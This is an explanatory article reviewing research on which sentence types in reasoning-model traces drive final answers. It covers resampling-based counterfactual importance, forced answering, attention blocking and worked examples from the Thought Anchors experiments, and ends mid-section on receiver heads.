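# Do planning and doubt sentences decide what a reasoning model answers?

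## Reasoning traces, sentence types and what it means for a sentence to matter

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out long working before it gives its final answer. Researchers call this working a chain of thought or a reasoning trace. Developers train such models partly by rewarding working that ends in a correct answer, which has brought large gains, especially in mathematics. In a trace on a mathematics problem, the model typically restates the question, proposes an approach, recalls a formula, calculates, expresses doubt about a result, checks it and sometimes starts again.

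The trace is ordinary text that reads like a record of how the model reached its answer, so researchers have looked in it for the sentences that decided the outcome. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) reported that sentences which set a plan or express doubt move the final answer more than sentences which calculate or recall facts. This is a little surprising, since one would expect the calculations to produce the answer. Later experiments support the finding in some settings but not in others, partly because researchers mean different things by a sentence that matters.

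A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. Each new token becomes part of the input for the next, so a different word early on can lead to a different method and a different answer. Bogdan and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6, which shifts probability towards the likelier tokens, and a top-p of 0.95, which excludes the least likely tokens, roughly those that make up the last 5% of the probability. For their main experiment they chose 10 hard problems that their model solved in 25% to 75% of its attempts.

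A printed trace is one sample from the very large number of traces that the model could have written. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Thought Branches* that a single trace is therefore a poor basis for saying what caused an answer. They recommend resampling, which means keeping the trace up to a chosen point, having the model write the rest many times, and looking at the spread of answers. Each complete continuation is called a rollout. If 80 of 100 rollouts end in the same answer, the estimate for that answer is 80%, with a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way, so small effects are hard to detect with 100 rollouts.

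### Eight types of sentence

To find which parts of a reasoning trace matter, Bogdan and colleagues divide it into sentences. They argue that a sentence is more coherent than a token and often matches what a language model would pick out as one step, whereas a paragraph is more likely to combine several steps. The traces in their experiment averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens.

Other researchers split traces at different points. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, split them at blank lines. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) also splits at blank lines, as well as before any sentence that opens with a word marking a new move in the reasoning. Under that rule, traces on competition problems averaged between 22 steps (for DeepSeek-R1) and 70 (for a Qwen3 model). Such a step may contain both a plan and the calculation that follows from it, which then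 share one label and one score. Because studies define steps differently, their figures for the share of "important steps" are not directly comparable.

Bogdan and colleagues sorted their sentences into eight types, adapting a scheme by Constantin Venhoff and colleagues. Their examples all come from one small problem, finding the area of a circle with a radius of 5 cm.

| Type | What the sentence does | Example | Share of sentences |
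|---|---|---|---|
| Problem setup | Reads or rephrases the problem | "I need to find the area of a circle with radius 5 cm." | 2.4% |
| Plan generation | States or decides what to do next | "I'll solve this by applying the area formula." | 15.5% |
| Fact retrieval | Recalls a fact, a formula or a detail of the problem | "The formula for the area of a circle is A = πr²." | 20.1% |
| Active computation | Does algebra, arithmetic or other manipulation | "Substituting r = 5: A = π × 5² = 25π." | 32.7% |
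| Uncertainty management | Expresses confusion, re-evaluates or backtracks | "Wait, I made a mistake earlier." | 14.0% |
| Result consolidation | Gathers up or summarises intermediate results | "So the area is 25π square cm" | part of the remaining 14.6% |
| Self checking | Verifies an earlier step | "Let me verify: πr² = π × 5² = 25π. Correct." | part of the remaining 14.6% |
| Final answer emission | States the final answer | "Therefore, the answer is" | 0.7% |

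The remaining 14.6% also includes sentences that fitted none of the types. Plans and doubts, the two types the claim is about, make up just under 30% of sentences, while calculation and recall make up more than half.

OpenAI's GPT-4o, a language model, was given the problem and the whole trace as numbered sentences, and it assigned one or more labels to each sentence. Some types are hard to tell apart. GPT-4o's instructions counted proposing alternative plans as uncertainty management, so a sentence in which the reasoning model drops one approach for another could count as a doubt or as a plan. In a trace about counting the digits in a book's page numbers, GPT-4o labeled a sentence containing "let me check the hundreds place for 4's again" as uncertainty management, but labeled one that began "Let me go through each step again" as self checking. Confusing plans with doubts does little harm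 to the 2025 finding because both types scored high, but confusing doubts with self checks could do more because self checks scored lower.

Bogdan and colleagues tested whether the labels correspond to anything in the reasoning model itself. They trained a simple classifier to predict a sentence's type from the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes text. The classifier achieved a macro-F1 of 0.71, a score that gives each sentence type equal weight and has a maximum of 1, and it correctly identified 79% of the uncertainty management sentences. The labels therefore correspond to something in the model, but because the classifier was trained on GPT-4o's labels, this result doesn't show whether a human reader would have chosen the same ones.

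### Four questions about a sentence

Researchers have tried at least four ways to measure how much a sentence matters, and each tests something different about the model.

- What would the model answer if it had to stop here? The experimenter cuts the trace after the sentence and makes the model answer at once, a procedure called forced answering. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, did this after every sentence.
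- What would the model answer if it had written something else here? The experimenter resamples from the start of the sentence and keeps the rollouts in which the new sentence has a different meaning. Bogdan and colleagues call the resulting difference in the answers counterfactual importance.
- What would the model answer if the sentence were missing? The experimenter deletes the sentence, leaves the others in place and asks for the answer. Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, count a step as important if the model cannot reach the correct answer without it.
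- How far did the sentence move the odds? The experimenter samples rollouts from just before the sentence and from just after it, and subtracts one success rate from the other. Du and colleagues call this change in the chance of a given answer the advantage of the step.

The same sentence can be decisive on one of these tests and irrelevant on another. Consider a harder problem with the same outline as the circle problem, where the model cannot guess the answer. Forced answering gives the plan almost no importance, because a model stopped right after choosing a method still has no number to give. It gives the calculation much more, because a model stopped right after that step has the answer. Resampling can reverse this ranking. A different plan may lead to a different method and a different answer, but once the model has settled on a method, it may well do the same calculation in nearly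 every rollout. The calculation sentence is then overdetermined, meaning that the model would get to the same place by almost any route from that point.

Deletion can give a different result from both. If the plan is deleted but the calculation remains, the model can read the result off the calculation. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* points out that deleting a step is also a stricter test than cutting the trace short. Deletion shows whether one particular step is necessary, while a cut shows only that some opening part of the trace is enough for the answer.

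The wording of a sentence is a poor guide to whether it matters. Du and colleagues describe two steps from one trace on a geometry problem, both of which begin with "Alternatively" and suggest a possible error. The earlier step raises the possibility that the model misread the problem setup, and the chance that the model would reach its eventual answer did not change. The later step checks the coordinates of a single point and finds a sign error, and that chance rose from about 52% to about 94%.

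Any comparison of answers needs a number to express the difference. If only one answer is of interest, a difference between two percentages will do, and advantage is exactly that. For the whole spread of answers Bogdan and colleagues use the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), which says how far one probability distribution lies from another. For two distributions P and Q over the possible answers *a*, the formula is:

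D(P ‖ Q) = Σₐ P(a) × ln( P(a) / Q(a) )

For counterfactual importance, P is the distribution of answers when the model writes a sentence with a different meaning, and Q is the distribution when it keeps the original. Suppose a problem has only two possible answers, 12 and 15. With the original sentence, 90 rollouts in 100 end in 12 and 10 end in 15. With a different sentence, the split is 50 to 50. The divergence is then 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), which is −0.294 + 0.805, or about 0.51. If the split with the different sentence were 85 to 15, the divergence would be about 0.01. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same.

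The measure has no sign, so a sentence that corrects an answer can score the same as one that makes it wrong. It also detects a change from one wrong answer to another, which a measure of accuracy would miss. The order of the two distributions matters too. Swapping P and Q in the first example gives 0.37 instead of 0.51.

### The earlier view that steps are dispensable

Bogdan and colleagues sum up earlier work as showing that many sentences in a chain of thought can be cut or rewritten with little loss of accuracy. One study they cite for this, *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Wang, Min and colleagues, 2022), supports a narrower claim. At the time, researchers got models to reason step by step by putting a few worked examples in the prompt. Wang and colleagues rewrote the reasoning in those examples and left the model free to write its own.

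In one example, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. The sound version of the reasoning adds 32 and 42 to get 74, then subtracts 35 to get 39. The invalid version subtracts 32 from 42, notes that the sister has 10 more, and uses an unexplained 6 to reach 39. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 got 48.5% right with sound examples in the prompt, 39.5% with invalid ones, and 15.4% with examples that contained no reasoning. When the model got the answer right after seeing invalid examples, its own steps were nearly always sound. Other changes to the examples lowered accuracy much more, to 23.1% when the steps came in the wrong order and to 11.0% when the reasoning had nothing to do with the question in the example. The experiment shows how little a model needs to learn from the reasoning in its prompt, but not whether it could do without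 the steps it writes itself.

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) intervened on the model's own text. They gave a 175-billion-parameter model eight multiple-choice tasks, cut its reasoning off after each sentence and asked for the answer. The reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three tasks, all sets of grade-school science questions, and more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems. In a further test, they replaced one sentence with a version that contained a mistake and let the model continue from there. Ranked by how much the answer depended on the reasoning, the tasks were in nearly the same order as before.

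Part of the explanation is that on the easiest science questions the model was right 96% of the time with or without reasoning, so the text could add little. On AQuA, reasoning raised accuracy from 28% to 43%. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions, however, reasoning improved accuracy by only one point, but the model's answers depended on the text more than they did on any other task except AQuA. Model size also played a role. On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after reasoning more often than the model with 175 billion.

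So the view that steps are dispensable had good support for easy questions and weak support elsewhere, and neither study deleted single sentences from a model's own reasoning. The reasoning that Lanham and colleagues studied also averaged only four sentences, which leaves little room for a plan, a doubt and a change of course. The traces of Bogdan and colleagues averaged 144.

### Why the experiments use open-weight models

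All but one of the researchers on the 2023 study worked at Anthropic, and they could test models that the company had not published. Researchers outside the AI companies mostly use open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. To cut, rewrite or delete part of a trace, an experimenter needs its full text and a way to feed the altered version back to the model as if the model had just written it. Scalena and colleagues, for example, add the model's own marker for the end of thinking after the shortened trace, followed by a phrase that leads straight into the answer. These experiments can't be done if a developer returns only the answer or a summary of the trace. Studies of a model's activations or attention need the parameters as well.

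The computation required further limits the choice of models. Running 100 rollouts from each sentence of an average trace in the experiment by Bogdan and colleagues would take about 14,400 rollouts. Most of the evidence on sentence types therefore comes from models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, models in the Qwen3 series and smaller models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. Bogdan and colleagues drew their main result from 20 traces, one correct and one incorrect for each of 10 problems.

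## The 2025 resampling experiment on mathematics problems

Bogdan and colleagues ran their main experiment in 2025 on R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek made by training an existing Qwen model on reasoning traces from the much larger DeepSeek-R1. The problems came from MATH, a public set of competition mathematics problems. The model attempted 1,000 of them 10 times each, and the experimenters chose 10 problems from those it got right three to seven times.

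They needed problems with mixed results because a sentence scores highly only if the answers change when the model writes something else in its place. On a problem where the model always gives the same answer, every sentence scores close to zero, so the sentences can't be usefully ranked. For the same reason, once more than 98% of the rollouts from some point in a trace agreed on an answer, they treated the model as having settled on it and left out all later sentences.

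### Scoring one sentence

The experimenters compute the counterfactual importance of a sentence in four steps.

1. Keep the trace up to and including the sentence, have the model write the rest 100 times, and record the final answers.
2. Go back to the point just before the sentence and have the model write the rest 100 times from there. Each rollout now begins with a new sentence of the model's own.
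3. Compare each new sentence with the original, and discard the rollouts in which the two mean the same.
4. Compute the KL divergence between the answers of the rollouts that are left and the answers from step 1.

The rollouts that keep one sentence start at the same point as the rollouts that replace the next one, so a single set of 100 can be used for both. Even with this reuse, 20 traces of average length need about 288,000 rollouts. Bogdan and Macar released the rollouts and the code, and wrote a plain-language summary of the work.

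In the second step, the model itself writes the replacement. Lanham and colleagues had inserted sentences containing mistakes, which the model might never have produced at that point, and it may respond differently to such sentences than to its own. Resampling avoids this problem, but the experimenter cannot control the replacement's content.

The third step requires a rule for deciding when two sentences mean the same thing. Bogdan and colleagues used a small embedding model, which turns a sentence into a list of 384 numbers so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. They compared two lists by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. A replacement counted as different if its similarity to the original was below 0.8. They chose 0.8 because it was the median similarity between the original sentences and their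 replacements. About half of all replacements therefore count as different by construction, and the threshold doesn't necessarily mark the point where a change of wording becomes a change of meaning.

In symbols, the counterfactual importance of a sentence Sᵢ is:

importance(Sᵢ) = D( p(A′ | Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ) ‖ p(A) )

A is the final answer of a rollout that keeps Sᵢ, and A′ is the final answer of a rollout that starts just before Sᵢ. Tᵢ is the sentence the model writes in place of Sᵢ, ≉ means that two sentences differ in meaning, and D is the KL divergence. Without the condition on Tᵢ, the formula gives a simpler score that uses all 100 rollouts from step 2. Bogdan and Macar's team call this score resampling importance.

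### A worked example

In an invented problem where all wrong answers count as one answer, the model writes 100 rollouts that keep a certain sentence and 100 that start just before it. In 60 of the second 100, the new sentence means the same as the original.

| Rollouts | Number | Right answers | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original sentence kept | 100 | 90 | 90% |
| Resampled, same meaning | 60 | 54 | 90% |
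| Resampled, different meaning | 40 | 16 | 40% |
| All resampled | 100 | 70 | 70% |

Counterfactual importance compares the 40% with the 90%:

0.4 × ln(0.4/0.9) + 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.1) = −0.32 + 1.08 ≈ 0.75

The result is in nats, the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural ones. Resampling importance compares the 70% with the 90%:

0.7 × ln(0.7/0.9) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.1) = −0.18 + 0.33 ≈ 0.15

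The unfiltered score is a fifth of the filtered one because in 60 of the rollouts the model reworded the same sentence and then did as well as before, which pulls the two distributions together. Bogdan and colleagues suggest that the unfiltered score may overestimate the importance of sentences that the model keeps rewriting in similar form. It is hard to see why, since repeats should normally lower the unfiltered score, as they do here, although chance can raise it for a single sentence.

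Filtering also removes information about how often the model would write something different. Suppose that only 5 of the 100 replacements had differed in meaning, and that 2 of those 5 had led to the right answer. The share of correct answers among them would still be 40%, and the filtered score would still be 0.75. But if 86 of the other 95 rollouts ended correctly, the unfiltered score would fall to about 0.002, because the model almost always writes a sentence with the same meaning anyway. Counterfactual importance therefore measures how much the answers would change if the model wrote something different at that point, regardless of how likely that is. The advantage of a step, as Du and colleagues define it, includes the replacements that repeat the original meaning.

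### The ranking by sentence type

On average, plan generation and uncertainty management had higher counterfactual importance than active computation and fact retrieval. Bogdan and colleagues plot each type's average score against its average position in the trace, and they describe the lead of plans and doubts as consistent. Among the rarer types, problem setup scored moderately high and final answer emission lowest. They interpret the result as showing that high-level sentences organise and steer the reasoning. Self checking fits poorly with this interpretation, because it scored lower than plans and doubts even though a decision to verify an earlier step also seems to be high-level.

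When the experimenters plotted the share of rollouts from each sentence onwards that ended correctly, the curve for a trace had sudden spikes and dips. Averages can hide this variation, since a high average for plans could come from many plans with a modest effect or a few with a very large one. The difference matters to a reader choosing which sentence to inspect in a given trace.

They then repeated the experiment on R1-Distill-Llama-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained in a similar way from one of Meta's Llama models. They used the same 10 questions, with one correct and one incorrect solution for each, and kept the same sampling settings and 100 rollouts per sentence. Plans and doubts again scored higher than calculations and recalled facts. They conclude that their approach captures something fundamental about chains of thought that does not depend on the particular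 model.

The second experiment makes it unlikely that the ranking is a quirk of one set of parameters, and the two models come from different families. But both learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1, so they may share its habits of announcing a plan or breaking off with "Wait". Repeating the experiment on a model that learned to reason in some other way would be a stronger test. The second experiment also used the same questions, so it adds no evidence on whether the ranking would hold for other problems.

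### Forced answering on the same traces

The experimenters also measured importance by forcing the model to answer 100 times after each sentence. A sentence's forced-answer importance is the KL divergence between the distributions of answers just before and just after it. Active computation scored highest on this measure, above both plans and doubts.

The same calculation can score high on one measure and low on the other. Suppose the model has chosen the right method for a problem and is about to carry out the last step. If it has to answer before that step, it guesses correctly in 10 cases out of 100, and if it has to answer just after, it is right in 95. With the earlier answers as P, the divergence is about 2.4. Now suppose the model continues freely instead. With the calculation in place, it ends up right in 95 rollouts out of 100. When it writes something else there, such as a remark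 about the units, it does the calculation a sentence or two later and is right in 94. The divergence is then about 0.001.

Bogdan and colleagues prefer resampling to forced answering, because forced answering misses the influence of an early sentence that makes a necessary later one likely. In one of their traces, about a number in base 16, forced answering showed no effect from the plan that resampling identified as the turning point.

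A plan's resampling score includes the effects of everything that follows from it, including the calculations that the model does because of the plan. Bogdan and colleagues describe counterfactual importance as a total effect, direct and indirect. A high score for a plan therefore does not mean that the model could reach the answer without the calculations. There is good reason to prefer forced answering for finding which sentence holds the information needed for the answer, while resampling is better suited to finding the point where the trace could have gone another way.

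### Why choices could matter more than calculations

When the experimenters had the model generate each sentence again, plans and doubts often changed meaning, while calculations and restatements of the problem did so less often. One would expect this, because there is only one sensible way to continue after "6 × 65536 =", but after a failed attempt the model could try another formula, test a small case, reread the question or give up on the approach.

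This explains the unfiltered score, since resampling a sentence can't change the answers much if the model nearly always writes one with the same meaning. It doesn't by itself explain the filtered score, which excludes those repeats and would be high for a calculation if the few different replacements led to different answers. For a calculation's filtered score to be low, a different sentence in its place must usually lead to the same result. The model may do the steps in another order, or do the same step a little later. A different plan is more likely to commit the model to another method, which may fail.

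If a replacement sentence contains an arithmetic slip, the model can also correct it later in the trace, and each correction lowers the calculation's score. Bogdan and colleagues say they did not formally examine error correction, so their data don't show how much of the low score for calculations comes from these corrections. The model may also return to its original idea a few sentences after writing a different replacement. To deal with this, Macar and colleagues later introduced resilience, which counts how many times an experimenter has to resample a sentence away before its content stops reappearing.

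When a sentence was removed, the model usually replaced a doubt with another doubt and a calculation with another calculation, but it often replaced plans and recalled facts with sentences of various other types. So for a typical doubt, the experiment compares a trace in which the model questions one thing with a trace in which it questions another. A high score for such a doubt means that it matters what the model doubts. It is much weaker evidence about whether the model would have done worse with no doubt at that point, because few of the replacement rollouts lack one.

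The same rollouts allow a closer look at how a plan or a doubt takes effect. For any pair of sentences in a trace, Bogdan and colleagues estimated how much the earlier one changes the chance that the later one appears:

importance(Sᵢ → S) = P(S appears | Sᵢ kept) − P(S appears | Sᵢ replaced by a different sentence)

A later sentence counts as appearing in a rollout if the rollout contains a sentence with a similarity to it above 0.8. In the trace mentioned earlier, the model has to say how many more 4s than 8s appear in the page numbers of a 488-page book. Its plan to count the 4s in the units place raised the chance of the sentence that starts the counting by 39 percentage points. Much later the model writes "Wait, that seems quite a large difference", and this doubt raised the chance of each of five later checking and doubting sentences by 25 to 32 points.

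But the sentence just before the doubt, which subtracts 98 from 187 to get 89, raised the chance of the doubt by 24 points and the chance of each of the same five later sentences by 16 to 28 points. The later checks can be attributed to either the doubt or the calculation, depending on which sentence one starts from. The total effects of neighbouring sentences overlap, and ranking sentences by type does not separate them.

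This trace is also one of the incorrect ones. The units place contains 49 fours, but the model counted 48, which made the difference 89 instead of 90. The last doubt in the list led it to check the hundreds place, where its count was already right. The plan was sound and the doubts prompted plenty of further work, but the miscount made the total wrong.

### How much 20 traces can show

The 20 traces contain about 2,900 sentences. Based on the shares of each type, roughly 940 are calculations, 580 are recalled facts, 450 are plans and 400 are doubts, although the experimenters scored only those that came before the model settled on an answer. Sentences from one trace are not independent, because they share a problem, a method and often a single turning point. The effective sample size is therefore closer to 10, the number of problems, than to 2,900. One problem where the choice of approach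 affects the answer unusually strongly could raise the average for plans by itself. The second model doubles the number of traces but leaves the number of problems at 10.

The choice of problems also limits the claim, because the method needs outcomes to vary and so can only describe problems that the model sometimes solves and sometimes doesn't. On easier problems, all sentences, including plans, would score close to zero. This selection probably doesn't explain why plans and doubts score highest, since outcomes on a problem could vary because of careless arithmetic just as well as because of a choice of method. But the mix of causes in these 10 problems determines the size of the lead, and 10 problems are too few to establish the usual mix. Bogdan and Macar call the work preliminary, and their open questions include how thought anchors vary across problem domains.

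The experiment also selects traces so that half reach a wrong answer. For a problem that the model solves seven times out of ten, this gives wrong traces more weight than in a random sample. The cut at 98% agreement affects sentence types unevenly if they are not spread evenly through the trace. For instance, it removes any doubts that the model writes after its answer is settled. Those doubts could hardly have changed the answer, so including them would have lowered the average for uncertainty management.

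#### Labels from a single model

GPT-4o assigned every label, and no second model or human annotator checked the ranking. Random labelling errors would do limited harm because they shrink the differences between sentence types. Errors that depend on a sentence's effect are more serious. GPT-4o's input included the text after the sentence it was labelling, so it may have been more likely to label a remark a plan when the model went on to act on it. If so, the labelling partly explains the high scores for plans. A fair test would label each sentence using only that sentence and the text before it.

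Some of the labels in the base-16 trace look questionable. GPT-4o labelled "Ah, perhaps because leading zeros are not counted" as plan generation, although the sentence only offers an explanation. It gave the same label to "Let me compute each term", which only announces a calculation. A short follow-up post, *exploration of counterfactual importance and attention heads*, describes a similar difficulty. It reran one problem after disabling some of the model's attention heads (the components that draw information from earlier text). Among the sentences labelled as plans, those whose importance rose most read like doubts, with phrases such as "wait" or "let me check". The post mentions possible labelling errors, but it covers only one problem, so it adds only a little evidence.

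Confusing plans with doubts does not undermine the broad finding. A bigger problem would be if the label "plan" were applied to any sentence that introduces a new idea. The finding would still be interesting, but it would be about new ideas, some of which appear as recalled facts.

#### Position in the trace

Problem setup comes on average about a tenth of the way through a trace, self checks mostly in the second half, and final answers about nine tenths of the way through. Their scores fall in the same order, from moderately high for setup to lowest for the final answer. This could reflect what the sentences do or their position alone, because early in a trace more remains undecided and any departure from the original can affect more of what follows.

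A chart of average score against average position shows the problem but doesn't remove it, because two types of sentence can have the same average position even if one occurs in the middle and the other at both ends. A better comparison would match each plan with calculations from the same part of the same trace, or rank each sentence only against sentences at points where the model had a similar chance of success.

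#### Noise from small samples

Bogdan and colleagues warn that counterfactual importance becomes unreliable when few of the 100 replacements differ in meaning, for example fewer than 10. They don't say which way this affects the ranking, but the affected sentences probably rank too high. KL divergence can't be negative, so random error in the estimated shares raises the score on average instead of canceling out.

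If a sentence has no effect, and the model is right 90% of the time whatever it writes there, the true score is zero. With only 5 replacements that differ in meaning, the estimated score still averages about 0.11, because all 5 may lead to the right answer, or 4, or 3, and none of these shares is exactly 90%. With 40 such replacements, the average falls to about 0.013. Both figures treat the 90% as exact, but in practice it is estimated from 100 rollouts, which raises the average a little more. The upward error is larger for problems with many possible wrong answers, roughly in proportion to the number of possible answers minus one.

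Calculations have fewer different replacements than plans or doubts, so this error should raise their scores more. They still scored low, so the true gap may be somewhat wider than the measured one. The moderately high score of problem setup is less reliable, because those sentences are rare and the model also tends to replace them with sentences that mean the same thing. Noise is a bigger problem when the method is used to find the most important sentence in a single trace, because the highest scores will tend to include sentences with very few different replacements and a lucky or unlucky run of answers.

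The similarity filter probably introduces an error in the opposite direction. A small general-purpose embedding model captures a sentence's topic and phrasing much better than the exact value of a number. In the page-number trace, a sentence that puts the units count at 49 differs by one digit from one that puts it at 48, so their similarity could easily exceed 0.8. The filter would then discard the rollout with the correct count as a repetition of the wrong one. The unfiltered score keeps such rollouts and would reflect the difference in the answers. If such pairs are common, counterfactual importance leaves out the cases in which a calculation matters most, where the model gets a number right in one rollout and wrong in another.

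## One solution followed sentence by sentence, and the evidence from attention

Bogdan and colleagues followed one of their 20 traces from start to finish to see how a single plan changes an answer, which an average score for all plans does not show. The problem asks how many binary digits, or bits, the base-16 number 66666 has. The answer is 19. Any base-16 digit can be written with four bits, so five digits seem to need 20. But 6 is 0110 in four bits, and a zero at the front of a number doesn't count. The first 6 therefore needs only three bits, and each of the other four sixes needs four, which makes 3 + 4 × 4 = 19.

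R1-Distill-Qwen-14B first works towards an answer of 20. It multiplies 5 by 4 in sentence 8 (counting from 0). Sentence 9 is a question about whether this always works, and sentence 10 concludes that it does. Sentence 12 reopens the question and mentions two ways to check: converting the number or looking for a leading zero. Sentence 13 proposes computing the decimal value and then finding how many bits it needs.

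The share of rollouts that end correctly falls steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then jumps at sentence 13, where the model chooses to convert the number to decimal. This choice of method changed the answer, and the sentence has the highest counterfactual importance in the trace. The model had voiced doubt twice before then, the second time naming the leading zero on which the answer depends, but neither doubt raised the share of correct rollouts. The share measured after sentence 12 includes every rollout in which the model went on to convert the number to decimal, so it would have risen if the doubts had made that step much more likely.

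Bogdan and colleagues also list five sentences that the model wrote in place of sentence 13. Two led to the right answer, one by converting the number to decimal and the other by converting it "step by step". The other three led to a wrong answer, even though in one of them the model started with the first digit and wrote it as 0110, with the leading zero.

A careful solver would get 19 by converting digit by digit. The decimal route seems to help this model because it avoids the rule of four bits per digit, which the model applies too readily. A model without that weakness would probably get 19 by either route, and sentence 13 would then score close to zero. The sentence's importance therefore depends on the model's tendencies as well as on what the sentence says.

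### The sentences that carry out the plan

| Sentences | What the model does |
|---|---|
| 14–19 | Writes 66666 as a sum of multiples of powers of 16 |
| 20–33 | Multiplies and adds, and gets 419,430 |
| 34–41 | Recalls the formula for the number of bits, places 419,430 between 2¹⁸ (262,144) and 2¹⁹ (524,288), and gets 19 |
| 42–45 | Compares 19 with the earlier 20 and concludes that there must be a mistake |
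| 46–60 | Repeats the decimal conversion and gets 419,430 again |
| 61–63 | Repeats the last step and gets 19 again |
| 64–73 | Returns to the clash and explains it by the leading zero |

Sentences 14 to 41 carry out the proposal in sentence 13 and add no new idea. GPT-4o labelled 20 of these 28 sentences as calculations or recalled facts. The model needs them to reach a number, but they are probably overdetermined once it has chosen the decimal route.

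Three of the 28 sentences are labeled as plans but only announce the next step of a method the model had already chosen. The plan label therefore covers both these sentences and the one that turned the solution around. If other traces are like this one, the high average for plans comes from a few sentences with a very large effect, and most plans matter about as little as the calculations that follow them.

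The model does not resolve the conflict between 19 and 20 at once. It first checks for an arithmetic error by repeating the same multiplications and additions in the same order, which would catch a careless slip but not a mistaken method. In sentence 66 it suggests that leading zeros don't count, but in sentence 71 it returns to the question of which answer is correct, and it doesn't explain the difference clearly until sentence 72. Rollouts do not all end correctly until they start from the end of this passage, after 74 sentences. The model had the right number by sentence 41, but its later doubts gave it a chance to go back to 20.

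### How one sentence changes the chance of a later one

A pair score measures how much one sentence changes the chance of a later one. In the page-number trace, a doubt can score as high as the plan to count the 4s. Near the end, the model writes "Wait, but just to be thorough" and goes back to the 4s in the hundreds place. This sentence raised the chance of a later check ("Correct. And for the tens place...") by 43 points, and the chance of the sentence that states the final answer by 41 points. The final answer is still wrong because of the earlier miscount, so a doubt can strongly affect what the model writes next without improving its answer. Pair scores therefore can't replace a score based on answers.

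Some pair scores are negative. Keeping sentence 39, where the model adds up its 4s as 48 + 50 + 89 = 187, made the late return to the hundreds place 22 points less likely. Keeping a clear count of some of the 8s made "Let me go through each step again" 16 points less likely. A plausible explanation is that a tidy subtotal makes the model less inclined to check. If so, calculations also influence how much the model doubts itself, and the subtotal of 187 did so despite containing the miscount.

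Many of the smaller scores could be due to chance. With 100 rollouts on each side, the margin of error for the difference between two shares is up to 14 points, and it is wider if the filter for meaning leaves fewer rollouts. Effects of about 40 points are well outside this margin, but an effect of 16 points is only just outside it. Bogdan and colleagues also list four early sentences that each raised the chance of one later doubt by 6 to 12 points, and none of these effects alone can be distinguished from chance. The published scores are probably somewhat too high, because the examples come from a chart of the 496 pairs formed by the 32 sentences with the largest total effects.

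The paper also defines the score inconsistently. The formula counts only replacements that differ in meaning from the original sentence, while the pseudocode counts all of them. If the published figures follow the pseudocode, they understate the effects of sentences that the model tends to rewrite with the same meaning, mostly calculations and restatements of the problem.

According to the abstract of the paper's October 2025 revision, links between sentences also help predict how difficult a problem is and how sequential or diffuse the reasoning is in different question domains.

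### Blocking attention to a sentence

Resampling examines only the text the model produces, while the paper's other two methods examine its attention. As a language model produces each token, each of its attention heads gives every earlier token a weight, which determines how much information the head takes from that token. Each head's weights add up to 1. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B has 1,920 heads, with 40 in each of its 48 layers.

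To measure a sentence's direct effect on later ones, Bogdan and colleagues rerun the model on the same trace while blocking attention to that sentence in every head and layer. At each later token, they compute the KL divergence between the model's next-token probabilities with and without the block. They then average the logarithms of these divergences over the tokens of each later sentence. A high score means the model relies on the earlier sentence to predict the words of the later one.

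Resampling measures the effect of a plan including everything that follows from it, whereas blocking attention measures only the effect of the words that the model takes from it directly. This difference shows in the base-16 trace, where none of the five links that Bogdan and colleagues pick out involves the plan in sentence 13. Three of them connect the recheck and the clash between the two answers: the doubt in sentence 12 is linked to the result of 19 bits in sentence 43 and to the explanation in sentence 66, and sentence 43 is linked to the question in sentence 65 of why the answers differ. The other two link sentence 32, which states 419,430, to the start of the recheck in sentence 46 and to "That seems correct" in sentence 59.

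They interpret the first three links as a possible circuit for self-correction, in which two conflicting conclusions lead the model to look for the cause. This fits the text, but at least one link has a simpler explanation. Sentence 12 contains "leading zero", and sentence 66 contains "leading zeros". Blocking the model's access to the first phrase will make the second harder to predict, whether or not the model reasoned from one to the other.

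The links from sentence 32 are easier to accept, because the recheck ends with 419,430 again and the model can only call this correct if it compares the two results. Here a calculation has a strong direct effect on later sentences, although calculations as a type score low on the resampling measure of effect on the answer.

Blocking attention also puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use, so the scores could reflect disruption rather than dependence between sentences. Bogdan and colleagues therefore compared the scores with the pair scores from resampling. The two correlated positively in 19 of the 20 traces, with an average rank correlation of 0.20 (where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none), rising to 0.34 among pairs fewer than five sentences apart. They consider these correlations substantial, given that the two methods measure partly different things and that resampling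 is noisy. Still, the agreement is too weak to support a detailed map of which sentences depend on which within a single trace.

*ReasoningFlow* (2026) gives a further reason for caution. It maps how the steps of a trace relate to one another in the text and tests whether scores from blocked attention can recover this map. The test used QwQ-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The scores did better than random guesses, but not significantly better than a rule that links each step to the nearest one, two or three steps.

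The model may not rely on the relations in the text. If so, we can learn little about the scores from the mismatch. But *ReasoningFlow* cites earlier work in which distance between steps alone added a lot of noise. This is a particular problem for the link from sentence 12 to sentence 66, which spans 54 sentences.

### Receiver heads and types of sentence

The third method identifies the earlier sentences that the model keeps attending to. For each attention head, Bogdan and colleagues averaged the attention that every sentence receives from later sentences, leaving out those fewer than four sentences away. Most heads spread their attention fairly evenly, but some concentrate it on a few sentences. Bogdan and colleagues call these receiver heads and found them using kurtosis, a statistic that is high when most values lie close together and a few lie far out.

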